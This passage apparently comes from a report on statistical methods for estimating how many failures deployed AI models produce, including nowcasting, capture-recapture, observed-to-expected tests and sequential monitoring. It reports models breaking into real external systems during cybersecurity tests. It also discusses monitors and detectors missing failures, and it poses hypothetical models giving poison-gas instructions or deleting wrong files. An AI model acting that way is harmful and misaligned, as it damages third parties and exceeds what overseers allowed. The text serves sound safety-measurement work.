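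Suppose that before looking at April's six records, the developer in the triangle example expects about 20 failures a month, with a standard deviation of about 6, and treats the 42% as exact. Using a gamma distribution, a common choice for rates, the updated estimate of λ for April is about 17. About 58% of those, or 10 failures, should not yet be recorded. Adding the six that are recorded gives a nowcast of 16, with a 95% range of 9 to 25, compared with 14 from the simple correction. The range would be wider if the developer also allowed for uncertainty about the 42%.

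Assuming that neighbouring months are similar makes the nowcast slow to reflect sudden changes. If an update on April 1 halved the failure rate, the nowcast will be too high at first because the model treats part of the fall as chance. A developer who wants to know whether an update worked should give the earlier months less weight in the April estimate and accept a wider uncertainty range.

In *Bayesian nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 outbreak in Germany, 2011* (2014), Michael Höhle and Matthias an der Heiden developed such a method to estimate how many people had entered hospital each day with a dangerous kidney complication of *E. coli* infection, including patients whose reports had not yet reached the authorities. Delays changed during the outbreak as the authorities intervened, so Höhle and an der Heiden extended their model to let delays vary over time.

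They could also check their nowcasts against the final numbers, which became known later. A developer can do the same if it keeps dated copies of its record. For example, it can use the copy from the end of April to nowcast April's total, then compare the result with April's count as of August. If the true totals keep falling outside the nowcasts' 95% ranges, the developer should not trust the next nowcast.

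A nowcast of the AI Incident Database would need the date each entry was created as well as the incident date. The entry numbers help date the entries, since Atherton's roundups show which numbers the editors added in which months. But the delays between incident and entry would not follow a stable distribution, because they depend heavily on what the editors decided to research.

### Publicity, searches and replaced models

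Nowcasting works best when reports arrive at a steady pace. Disease reports nearly do, because hospitals and laboratories send them routinely, but reports of AI failures can arrive in bursts.

A newspaper story about a chatbot may prompt users to report failures this week that they would otherwise have reported two months later. Suppose April had 14 failures, and a story raised the share reported within the month from 42% to 84%. The developer would have about 12 records at the end of April instead of 6. Dividing by the usual 42% to correct for late reports would then give an estimate of about 28 failures, twice the true number. The correction would make the count worse, since 12 was already close to 14.

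As with stimulated reporting, the dates of the failures can reveal this. The reports that arrived in April lie on one diagonal of the triangle: 6 for failures in April, 7 for March, 3 for February and 2 for January. Publicity should raise counts along the whole diagonal, not just the count for April failures. Clearing a backlog also leaves fewer reports to arrive in May and June, while reports that users would otherwise never have sent don't cause this dip.

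**Retrospective searches add old cases in a batch.** On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found some that day in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing.

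The delay between an April break-in and its discovery in July reflects when the company decided to look. If it had looked in May, the delay would have been a few weeks, and if it had looked in December, eight months. A model fitted to a reporting triangle of such cases would estimate that failures tend to take three months to surface, when that delay reflects the timing of the search.

Public databases also receive entries in batches for the same reason. Atherton noticed manipulated videos in coverage of Kosovo's 2026 election and then searched back through older local press reports. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and six of these are about events from August to December 2025. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred.

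A developer should therefore count failures found by searches separately from those that arrived as reports. Search counts don't need the correction for reporting delay, because a search of every transcript up to July 23 is about as likely to find a failure from July 22 as one from April. To correct a search count, the developer instead needs to know the search's sensitivity, which is the share of the failures in the transcripts that it finds.

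**A model may be replaced before its failure count is complete.** OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 came about ten weeks apart on average. With the arrival shares from the first example, only about 55% of a model's records have arrived after two months of use. The developer has to decide whether to release the successor while nearly half of the current model's records are still missing.

Late reports are also harder to use once a model has been replaced. A user who discovers in June that a chatbot gave false tax advice in February may not know which model wrote it. The developer can check the log if it still has one. Otherwise, it may attribute the failure to the model in use when the complaint arrived, which makes the old model look safer and the new one more dangerous.

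The complete count is still worth waiting for. It comes too late to affect the next model's release, but it shows how far off the forecast was, which is useful because the developer will probably use a similar method to forecast failures in the model after that.

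## Estimating missed failures from overlapping sources

Even after correcting for delay, a failure count leaves out failures that never enter the record. If a developer has two separate sources, such as a classifier and user reports, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

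### The two-list estimate

Suppose a classifier finds 40 failures in a quarter and users report 15, including 6 that the classifier also found. The developer then knows of 40 + 15 − 6 = 49 distinct failures.

Let N be the true total, p₁ the chance that the classifier finds a failure and p₂ the chance that a user reports it. If the two are independent, the expected length of each list and the expected overlap are

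**n₁ = N × p₁, n₂ = N × p₂, m = N × p₁ × p₂**

Multiplying n₁ by n₂ gives N² × p₁ × p₂, which is N × m. Therefore

**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m**

In the example, this is 40 × 15 / 6 = 100. The classifier found 6 of the 15 failures that users reported, or 40%. If the 40 failures it found in total are also 40% of all failures, there were 100. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains that the mathematician George Pólya made the same argument in 1975 about two proofreaders looking for errors in a text.

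The formula tends to give totals that are too high when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none. Chapman's version reduces this problem:

**estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

This gives a total of about 93 failures, so about 44 are missing from both lists. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 66 to 163 because the overlap is only 6.

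### Real failures, correctly matched

Both lists have to cover the same fixed set of failures, contain only real ones, and allow the developer to tell which entries match. Small mistakes have large effects. In the example, where the simple formula gives 100:

| Mistake | Change to the lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's list also includes 10 false alarms | n₁ = 50 | 125 |
| Users also report 5 failures from the previous quarter | n₂ = 20 | 133 |
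| Staff overlook one of the matches | m = 5 | 120 |
| Staff wrongly match two more reports | m = 8 | 75 |

Matching is easier in medicine, where patients often have an official ID number. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* describes how researchers in Taiwan matched reports of miscarriages to medical records by each resident's identifier, allowing dates to differ by up to seven days. An AI developer can match by account and date, but someone who complains about "a wrong answer last week" may have had thirty conversations that week, and someone who complains to a newspaper may not give an account name.

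The estimate is right on average if the chance of capture varies between cases on one list but not on the other, so the usual assumption that every case has the same chance is stricter than necessary. Suppose 100 failures happen in traffic that the classifier can read and another 100 in traffic that it can't. The classifier finds 40 of the readable ones. If users report 15% of failures everywhere, they report 30, of which 6 match, and 40 × 30 / 6 = 200, the correct total. But if users of the unreadable traffic never report anything, the estimate falls to 100. A random audit would be an ideal second list because it gives every conversation the same chance of selection, but it finds too few rare failures.

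### When one source predicts the other

The real trouble starts when a failure's chances on the two lists are related. Some failures are easier for everyone to find:

| Kind of failure | Number | Classifier finds | Users report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 15 | 6 |

The lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100, but there were 150 failures. Positive dependence between the sources makes the estimate too low. Failures that neither source can find, such as convincing false answers, still have no effect on the estimate.

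Negative dependence makes the estimated total too high. Suppose a model gives instructions for a poison gas 50 times and deletes the wrong files 50 times. The classifier finds 35 of the poison answers and 5 of the deletions. Users report 14 of the deletions but only one of the poison answers, because the users who got those answers wanted them. The lists again have 40 and 15 entries, but the average overlap is only about 2, so the estimate is nearly 300 instead of 100. A developer could avoid this error by estimating each kind of failure separately, if it had enough failures of each kind to get a usable overlap.

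If the two lists came from two AI detectors, they would probably be positively dependent, because the detectors make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident errors by one automated judge. Three language models judged the same material and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when 121 were expected.

Running one detector several times is no better for estimating missed failures. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), AI scanners searched for 95 known software flaws. The best model found 65 of them in four passes, while forty runs by ten models together found 84. Overlap between the best model's passes mostly helps to estimate how many flaws that model can find, so the estimate could leave out many of the other 30. All forty runs missed 11 of the flaws, even though AI systems had originally discovered all 95.

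### Two counts of kidney injuries

Drug-safety researchers have used the method to estimate how many reactions doctors fail to report. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) applied it to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a hospital in Amiens, France. A search of patient records found 445 cases, the national pharmacovigilance database had 36, and 27 were on both lists. That made 454 known cases, and the estimated total was 593, with a 95% interval of 485 to 702. By this estimate, doctors had reported 6.1% of the injuries, almost exactly the median in Hazell and Shakir's review.

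The true total may be higher than the estimate. Of the reported injuries, 52.8% were in the most severe grade, compared with 17.7% of the unreported ones. If severe injuries are also easier to find in patient records, the two lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. Rey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for independence with only two lists, but they argue that the sources were independent because the department that supplied the hospital data doesn't usually report drug reactions. That makes it less likely that one list fed the other, but severity could still affect which injuries appear on each list.

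A similar study in Angers, *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021), found 460 cases through a hospital search and 67 through doctors' reports, with 59 in both. Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 521, only 53 more than the 468 known cases. The hospital search started from diagnosis codes and missed eight reported cases because nobody had entered a code for kidney injury. The estimate accounts correctly for other uncoded cases only if doctors were as likely to report an uncoded injury as a coded one.

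### Allowing for dependence

A developer with two lists can at least calculate how much dependence would change the answer. Let α be the odds that the classifier finds a failure that users reported, divided by the odds that it finds one they didn't report. Independence means that α is 1. The number of failures on neither list is then

**α × (classifier only × users only) / both**

In the example, this is α × 34 × 9 / 6, or 51α. Adding the 49 known failures gives the total:

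| α | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 151 |
| 3 | 202 |
| 5 | 304 |

The mixture of obvious and subtle failures corresponds to an α of about 2. If the developer had forecast 200 failures, the forecast would be consistent with the lists at an α of about 3, which seems plausible for two sources that are both more likely to include blatant failures.

A third list allows the developer to estimate α. Suppose staff also search for failures by hand and find 20:

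| | Staff found | Staff did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and users | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier only | 9 | 25 |
| Users only | 2 | 7 |
| Neither | 6 | unknown |

The developer can fill in every cell for the failures that staff found. Under independence, the bottom cell would contain 9 × 2 / 3 = 6 failures, which matches the actual count, so α is 1 there. If α is also 1 among failures that staff did not find, the unknown cell is 25 × 7 / 3, or about 58. Adding the 55 known failures brings the total to about 113.

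Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each cell's expected count is the sum of a constant, a term for each list and a term for each pair of lists that may depend on each other. With three lists, that makes seven terms for seven known cells, and the model predicts the eighth. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* describes such a model for three sources of disease reports, with adjustments for year, place, age and sex.

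A single matching error or a different choice of model can change the prediction greatly. Suppose staff fail to notice that one of the two failures in the "users only" row of the staff column is on both lists. It is then counted as two failures, one reported only by users and one found only by staff. α now appears to be 2.3, and the estimated total rises from 113 to 212. For the original table, a simpler model that assumes all three lists are independent gives a total of about 77. Analysts often choose between such models with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra terms, but models that fit the known cells about equally well can give very different estimates for the unknown one.

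*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that an empty cell can leave some of the terms undefined. Empty cells would often occur with rare AI failures. Adding lists doesn't remove the need for an untestable assumption, which in the example is that α is the same for failures that staff found and failures they didn't. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) calls this extrapolation from observed to unobserved cases the fundamental problem of capture-recapture.

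### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic's searches for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests show how reassuring an overlap can look.

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August 2026 | A set that the July search had left out | A fourth incident, from January 2026 |
| Later, wider scan | About 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and no others as severe |

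The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set while assembling transcripts for METR.

Treated as two lists, the July search has 3 incidents and the wider scan has 4, with 3 appearing in both. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of (4 × 5) / 4 − 1 = 4, so no incidents seem to be missing. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero, as it does whenever one list contains all of the other, however short the lists are.

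The two searches did not cover the same population. The January incident was not among the July transcripts, so the July search could not have found it. Within the transcripts that both covered, the two searches found the same three incidents. For the hundreds of millions of transcripts that only the wider scan covered, there is no second list to compare, so overlap cannot be used to estimate how many failures were missed.

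The searches were also far from independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider scan, and would presumably have revised a scan that missed them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that rediscovering a known software flaw is a useful regression test but a poor measure of discovery, because knowing the target makes the search easier. Even if the scan had been blind, finding all four would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%.

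Both searches could also miss the same incidents. The first stage of the wider scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so Claude never reviewed transcripts in which those signs were absent or unrecognised. Anthropic reports finding no other incidents "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

The victims could have provided a more independent list, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Their list was therefore empty and could not overlap with any other. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and that incident is not one of the four.

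The count also depends on whether incidents or test runs are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. All seven runs used tests from one outside firm that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. The searches therefore don't provide a failure rate for customer use, where Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely.

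The wider scan is still better evidence than the July search alone. It covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts, and would probably have found at least one new break-in if there had been many similar ones. If the scan would catch half of all such incidents, it would have about a 3% chance of missing all five if there were five others, and a 50% chance of missing the only one if there were just one.

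### Planting known failures

Planting failures in the traffic is a form of capture-recapture in which the developer creates one of the lists. If the developer plants K failures and the detector finds k of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real failures is n × K / k. The developer knows what it planted, so it can easily match the two lists. The estimate is too low if planted failures are easier to find than real ones.

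In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor read records of AI agents at work and flagged all 44 in which a planted failure had occurred. That puts its sensitivity for such failures above about 92%. It also flagged 33 of the 56 records in which the planted failure had not occurred, though some of those flags may have been for other real problems.

Detectors seem to do much worse on defects that arose naturally. The best AI code reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught about a third of known defects in real software. The test set may have been too easy, because a language model had first kept only the defects it classified as detectable. One product's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* and *EAIR* used different tasks, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

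Tests that plant only one failure per conversation can also mislead, because a detector that stops after the most obvious problem would look excellent in them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI auditors on records with two planted defects. The auditors reported exactly one defect in 62% to 100% of tasks, depending on the auditor and task, and both in at most 33%.

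A developer can make planted failures more realistic by copying real ones that other sources found, especially those the detector missed. It should set some of these aside when improving the detector. Otherwise, it will measure how well the detector finds failures its engineers have already studied.

### Counting kinds of failure

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of how often a deployed AI model misbehaves. The nearest published calculation concerns the errors of text classifiers. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares two ways of finding betting markets about Africa and Latin America in a sample of 2,000. A keyword search found 49, a classifier based on meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula puts the total at 90.9, compared with the 75 found by at least one method.

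The study doesn't treat 90.9 as a reliable total, because the two methods tend to find the same markets. Reading the 26 markets that the keyword search missed was more useful. Most were about sports or otherwise out of scope, but one pointed to a known fault, in which the software dropped markets that named a country's leader but not the country. An AI developer with two lists of failures could also read the entries that appear on only one. These show what the other source tends to miss, even if the overlap is too unreliable to give a total.

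Related methods estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen. Suppose that users have reported 20 kinds of failure once each and 8 kinds twice each. Chao's lower bound puts the number of kinds that nobody has reported at

**(kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)**

or 20² / 16 = 25. It is a lower bound because kinds that are unusually hard to notice add to the unseen number without adding much to the other two. The bound assumes many independent chances to see each kind, and it can fail with a few lists of very different lengths. Applied to the original two lists, with 43 failures on one list and 6 on both, it would give 154 missing failures instead of 51. It also requires staff to keep duplicate reports. If they merge them, a kind that five users reported will look as if only one did.

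The Good-Turing method (1953) estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 100 sessions, that chance is roughly 12%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to measure how much of a machine-learning system's use falls in situations that its data barely cover.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a related upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it. This matters because a developer who keeps testing until an ordinary estimate looks good tends to stop on a lucky result. They tested the limit on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds. With perfect labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind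 of failure in the next session was below 10%.

That limit is very loose for tail risk. By the rule of three, we would need about three million sessions with no new kind of failure to show that new kinds appear in fewer than one session in a million.

Using an AI grader and checking only some of its labels cut the average number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee then also requires every true failure to have some chance of being checked, whatever label the grader gave it.

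## Drug-safety tests for small and biased counts

Drug-safety specialists often have to decide whether a handful of reports is more than they should have expected. For vaccines, they commonly use observed-to-expected analysis, which compares the number of reported cases with the number that would have occurred by coincidence:

**expected cases = doses given × length of the risk window × normal rate of the illness**

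The risk window is the period after a dose in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness. Suppose a country gives a million doses, the window is 21 days, and the illness normally affects 10 people per 100,000 each year. About six people should then fall ill within the window even if the vaccine is harmless, so 20 reports would be a reason to investigate.

### Testing a forecast against the count

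For an AI model, the developer replaces the normal rate with the forecast and multiplies it by the exposure and the recording probability. In the running example, the forecast implied 100 failures in the quarter and the developer recorded 6. The table shows how surprising that count would be if the forecast were right.

| Recording probability | Expected count | Observed / expected | Chance of 6 or fewer | Chance of 6 or more |
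|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 21 | 0.29 | 1 in 8,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.15 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.60 | 13% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.2 | 76% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3.0 | almost 100% | 1.7% |

Whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on the recording probability. At 0.21, the forecast was almost certainly too high. At 0.05, a count of 6 is consistent with it, and at 0.02 the forecast looks too low. The 95% interval for a count of 6 runs from 2.2 to 13.1, so the count is compatible with the forecast at any recording probability from about 0.02 to 0.13. To claim that the forecast was too high, a developer has to show that they record more than 13% of failures, which is easier than measuring the exact percentage.

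*The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes how makers of COVID-19 vaccines also reran their analyses as if people had reported only 50% or 25% of cases. With 10 reports and 20 expected cases, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5 if every case was reported, 1 if 50% were and 2 if 25% were. Even 25% could be too high, since the median reporting rate in Hazell and Shakir's review of drug reactions was 6%, although publicity during the pandemic probably encouraged reporting.

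The method had a poor record as an early warning. European regulators required it for COVID-19 vaccines, and by late 2023 some companies were calculating over 600 ratios per report. Some ratios were above 1, but none led the companies to a new safety problem. If each ratio had a 2.5% chance of appearing high by luck, 600 of them would produce 15 false alarms on average. Serradell and most of the other contributors had an interest in finding this work excessive, because they worked for the vaccine makers that had to do it.

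The analyses also missed a real problem, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart). It was on the list from the start, but its initial ratios were not high. The Israeli health ministry noticed cases in young men, and the ratios rose only when companies split their data by age and sex.

The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer expects to record 20 failures in chats and 1 in agent tasks, but records 16 and 5. The total of 21 matches the forecast, but agent tasks produced five times as many recorded failures as expected. The chance of recording 5 or more when expecting 1 is about 1 in 270. Developers should choose such groups before looking at the data, because a search through hundreds of groups will usually turn up a result that unlikely.

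The observed and expected counts also need the same definition. One regulator asked a company to include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory syndrome. Sepsis is hundreds of times as common as the syndrome, so the ratio of observed to expected cases became meaningless. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it forecast the number of answers giving usable instructions for a poison gas but counted every answer that discussed one.

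Even careful comparisons can be biased. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested such comparisons on outcomes that vaccines do not cause and on artificial safety problems added to the data. In large databases, the methods missed at most 20% of the artificial problems but raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes. A developer could run a similar check by comparing two periods in which it changed nothing. If the comparison shows a rise in the failure rate, the expected counts are probably wrong.

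Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers is the closest AI example, with a ratio of 0.18 for injury crashes. Waymo can make this comparison because it knows its mileage and has human drivers as a benchmark. A chatbot developer usually has only its own forecast or the previous model's rate to compare against.

### When the count is zero

If the developer records no failures, the ratio of observed to expected is zero whether it expected 3 or 300. An upper limit on the failure rate is more informative. The rule of three gives one, with effective exposure in place of exposure to allow for missed failures:

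**upper 95% limit = 3 / (exposure × recording probability)**

When no failures are recorded, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the product of the number of conversations and the probability that a failure is recorded. For 100 million conversations, the limit is 0.14 failures per million if that probability is 0.21, and 0.6 per million if it is 0.05. A developer who forgot about unrecorded failures would calculate a limit of 0.03 per million. With one recorded failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

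When the recording probability is uncertain, using its average gives an upper limit on the failure rate that is too low. Suppose the developer thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.21 or 0.01. The average is 0.11, which gives a limit of 0.27 failures per million. But at that failure rate, the developer would have a 38% chance of recording nothing, mostly because the recording probability might be 0.01. The chance falls to 5% only at 2.3 failures per million, so that should be the limit. It depends almost entirely on the pessimistic case, so evidence that rules out very poor detection is more useful than a better estimate of the average.

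### Reports without a denominator

Outsiders often have reports about several AI models but don't know how much people use each one. Drug-safety specialists handle this problem with disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that researchers developed the method because they usually don't know how many people use a medicine.

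The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | This failure | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Other models | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |

The failure accounts for 12 of the 200 reports about model A (6%) and 30 of the 2,000 reports about other models (1.5%). The proportional reporting ratio is 6% / 1.5% = 4, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 7.7.

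Definitions of the proportional reporting ratio vary. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) starts from the failure instead of the model, comparing the model's share of reports of this failure with its share of reports of other failures. Model A accounts for 12 of the 42 reports of this failure and 188 of the 2,158 reports of others, which gives a ratio of 3.3. The reporting odds ratio, (12/188) / (30/1,970) = 4.2, is the same whether the calculation starts from the failure or the model.

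These ratios are useful because some reporting biases cancel. For example, users might report one in 50 of model A's failures and one in 10 of other models' failures. If they report all kinds of failure at the same rate within each model, each kind makes up the same share of a model's reported failures as of its actual failures.

**The ratio does not measure the rate of harm.** Suppose people held 100 million conversations with model A and 100 million with the other models combined. The database has 0.12 reports of this failure per million conversations for model A and 0.30 for the others. If users are equally willing to report, model A has less than half the others' failure rate, despite its ratio of 4. Its ratio is high because, compared with the other models, it has even fewer reports of everything else. A model that failed three times as often as its competitors in every category would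 have a ratio of 1.

A high ratio is therefore only a reason to look more closely. One common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and Model A's is about 20. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied these thresholds to old reports from the Australian state of Victoria. The thresholds would have flagged two known vaccine problems 15 and 11 days before the actual alerts.

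Three common problems with reports can change model A's ratio without any change in the model:

| What happens | New figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A news story doubles reports of this failure by model A | 24 of 212 | 7.5 |
| Six of model A's 12 reports turn out to be duplicates | 6 of 194 | 2.1 |
| A scandal adds 300 reports of the same failure by a rival | 330 of 2,300 for other models | 0.4 |

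The last problem is masking, where the rival's reports make the failure seem normal and so hide model A's excess. Analysts can check for this by removing the rival's reports and recalculating.

### Shrinking ratios based on few reports

Ratios based on very few reports can be enormous by chance. Tan and colleagues give the example of one report where the expected number is 0.01, a ratio of 100. Bayesian methods pull such a ratio towards 1 by combining it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the ratio before seeing the reports. With a gamma distribution as the prior, the result is

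**shrunk ratio = (observed + α) / (expected + β)**

where α and β set how strongly the prior pulls. If both are 0.5, the ratio of 100 becomes 1.5/0.51, or 2.9.

Model A's expected count is 42 × 200/2,200 = 3.8, the number of reports of this failure it would have if the failure made up the same share of every model's reports. The raw ratio of observed to expected is 3.1, and shrinkage reduces it only to 2.9. The product with a single report has the same shrunk ratio, but its 95% interval is much wider, at 0.2 to 9.2 compared with 1.5 to 4.7 for model A, so it may have no excess at all.

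Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data instead of choosing it in advance. One well-known version, the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, fits a mixture of two gamma distributions to all the combinations of drug and harm in a database. One distribution can represent the many combinations with ratios near 1, and the other the few with real excesses. This works because drug databases cover thousands of drugs and harms. Five AI models and 20 kinds of failure make only 100 combinations, which is not much data for estimating a prior. Some of those combinations would also be impossible, such as a text-only model producing a fake photograph, and their zero counts can distort the fit.

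Shrinkage doesn't make the method accurate. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard shrunken measure on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. The measure flagged 50% of the harms that the agency later added to the drugs' labels. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the combinations of drug and adverse event that never reached a label.

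They then had the method use reports of similar harms too, so that reports of one kind of swelling could strengthen the evidence for another. This raised the share of harms it detected to 57% and detected them five months earlier on average, but false alarms rose to about a third. AI developers could try the same with related failures, such as harassment and threats.

No disproportionality analysis of AI incidents seems to have been published, and the public databases are probably too small for a useful one. Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. A table of 50 products by 20 kinds of harm has 1,000 cells, so most would contain zero or one incident. A company that receives thousands of complaints about several of its own models would have much better data, but it would also know how much each model is used and could calculate rates directly instead.

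### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A developer will want to know about a dangerous model before the end of the quarter, so it may test the failure count every week or month. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the total so far has less than a 5% chance of being that high under a forecast of one recorded failure a month. Even if the forecast is right, each test adds another opportunity for a false alarm.

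| Month | Expected total | Total that raises an alarm | Chance of that total or more | Chance of any false alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 7.8% |

No single test has more than a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, but the six together have a 7.8% chance. If the developer kept testing forever, a false alarm would be certain.

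Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Abraham Wald developed the first one, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It compares two specific possibilities, such as a normal failure rate and a doubled one. If the second possibility is poorly chosen, the test can detect a harm late or miss it entirely (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*).

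The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, uses whatever increased rate fits the data best. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes, analysts compute a log likelihood ratio at each check. This measures how much better the best-fitting rate explains the count than the expected rate does. For a Poisson count c with expected value μ, it is

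**c × ln(c/μ) − c + μ**

when c is above μ, and zero otherwise. Eight failures against three expected give 8 × ln(8/3) − 8 + 3, or 2.85.

Before monitoring starts, the analysts choose the number of checks and the overall chance of a false alarm they will accept, often 5%. They then calculate a critical value that keeps the chance within that limit. In the example, a critical value of 2.30 works for six monthly checks. An alarm then requires totals of 4, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 12 failures in months 1 to 6, one more than before in each of months 3 to 6. This lowers the overall chance of a false alarm from 7.8% to 4.9%.

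The test can still miss real problems. If the true failure rate were twice the forecast, it would have about a 60% chance of raising an alarm within six months, but only a 26% chance within two. The shorter window matters because OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 came about ten weeks apart. Checking more often helps a little, and Silva and Kulldorff, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, advise monitors to get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. But a continuous test can raise an alarm after a single early failure, so some vaccine monitors have required at least two or three adverse events first.

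### A real signal, a missed one and a false one

Rotavirus vaccines show both what sequential monitoring can detect and how much it can miss. The US maker of the first one withdrew it in 1999 because it caused intussusception, in which the intestine folds in on itself, in about one extra infant per 10,000. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) describes trials of two successors, Rotarix and RotaTeq, with at least 60,000 infants each. These trials were large enough to detect a risk as large as the first vaccine's, but not a much smaller one.

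After approval, researchers monitored both rotavirus vaccines through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that analyses health-care records. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination* (2014) reports a sequential analysis of 207,955 doses of Rotarix. There were six cases of intussusception within a week of vaccination, 8.4 times the expected number, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*. The expected number was therefore about 0.7, and the chance of six or more cases at that rate was about 1 in 10,000. Six cases were enough to detect the higher risk because the researchers had good records of both doses and illnesses.

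For RotaTeq, a study in the same network found no significant increase in intussusception after 309,844 first doses. The ratio for the first week was 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 6.8. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) notes that the study could not rule out an extra risk below one in 65,287. Their own larger study, which used insurance records, found an extra risk of about 1.5 per 100,000 first doses, or one in 67,000, which is just below the limit of what the earlier study could rule out.

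Sequential monitoring also raises alarms that fade. In late 2022, the network detected a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster, and US authorities announced it in January 2023. The signal weakened over eight weeks and no other monitoring system found it, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) later found that strokes were 0.90 times as common in the three weeks after that booster as at other times (95% interval 0.73 to 1.12).

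Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded that some of the network's false signals were preventable but others would be unavoidable in any such system. An AI developer has an advantage because it can often read the transcripts behind an alarm within hours.

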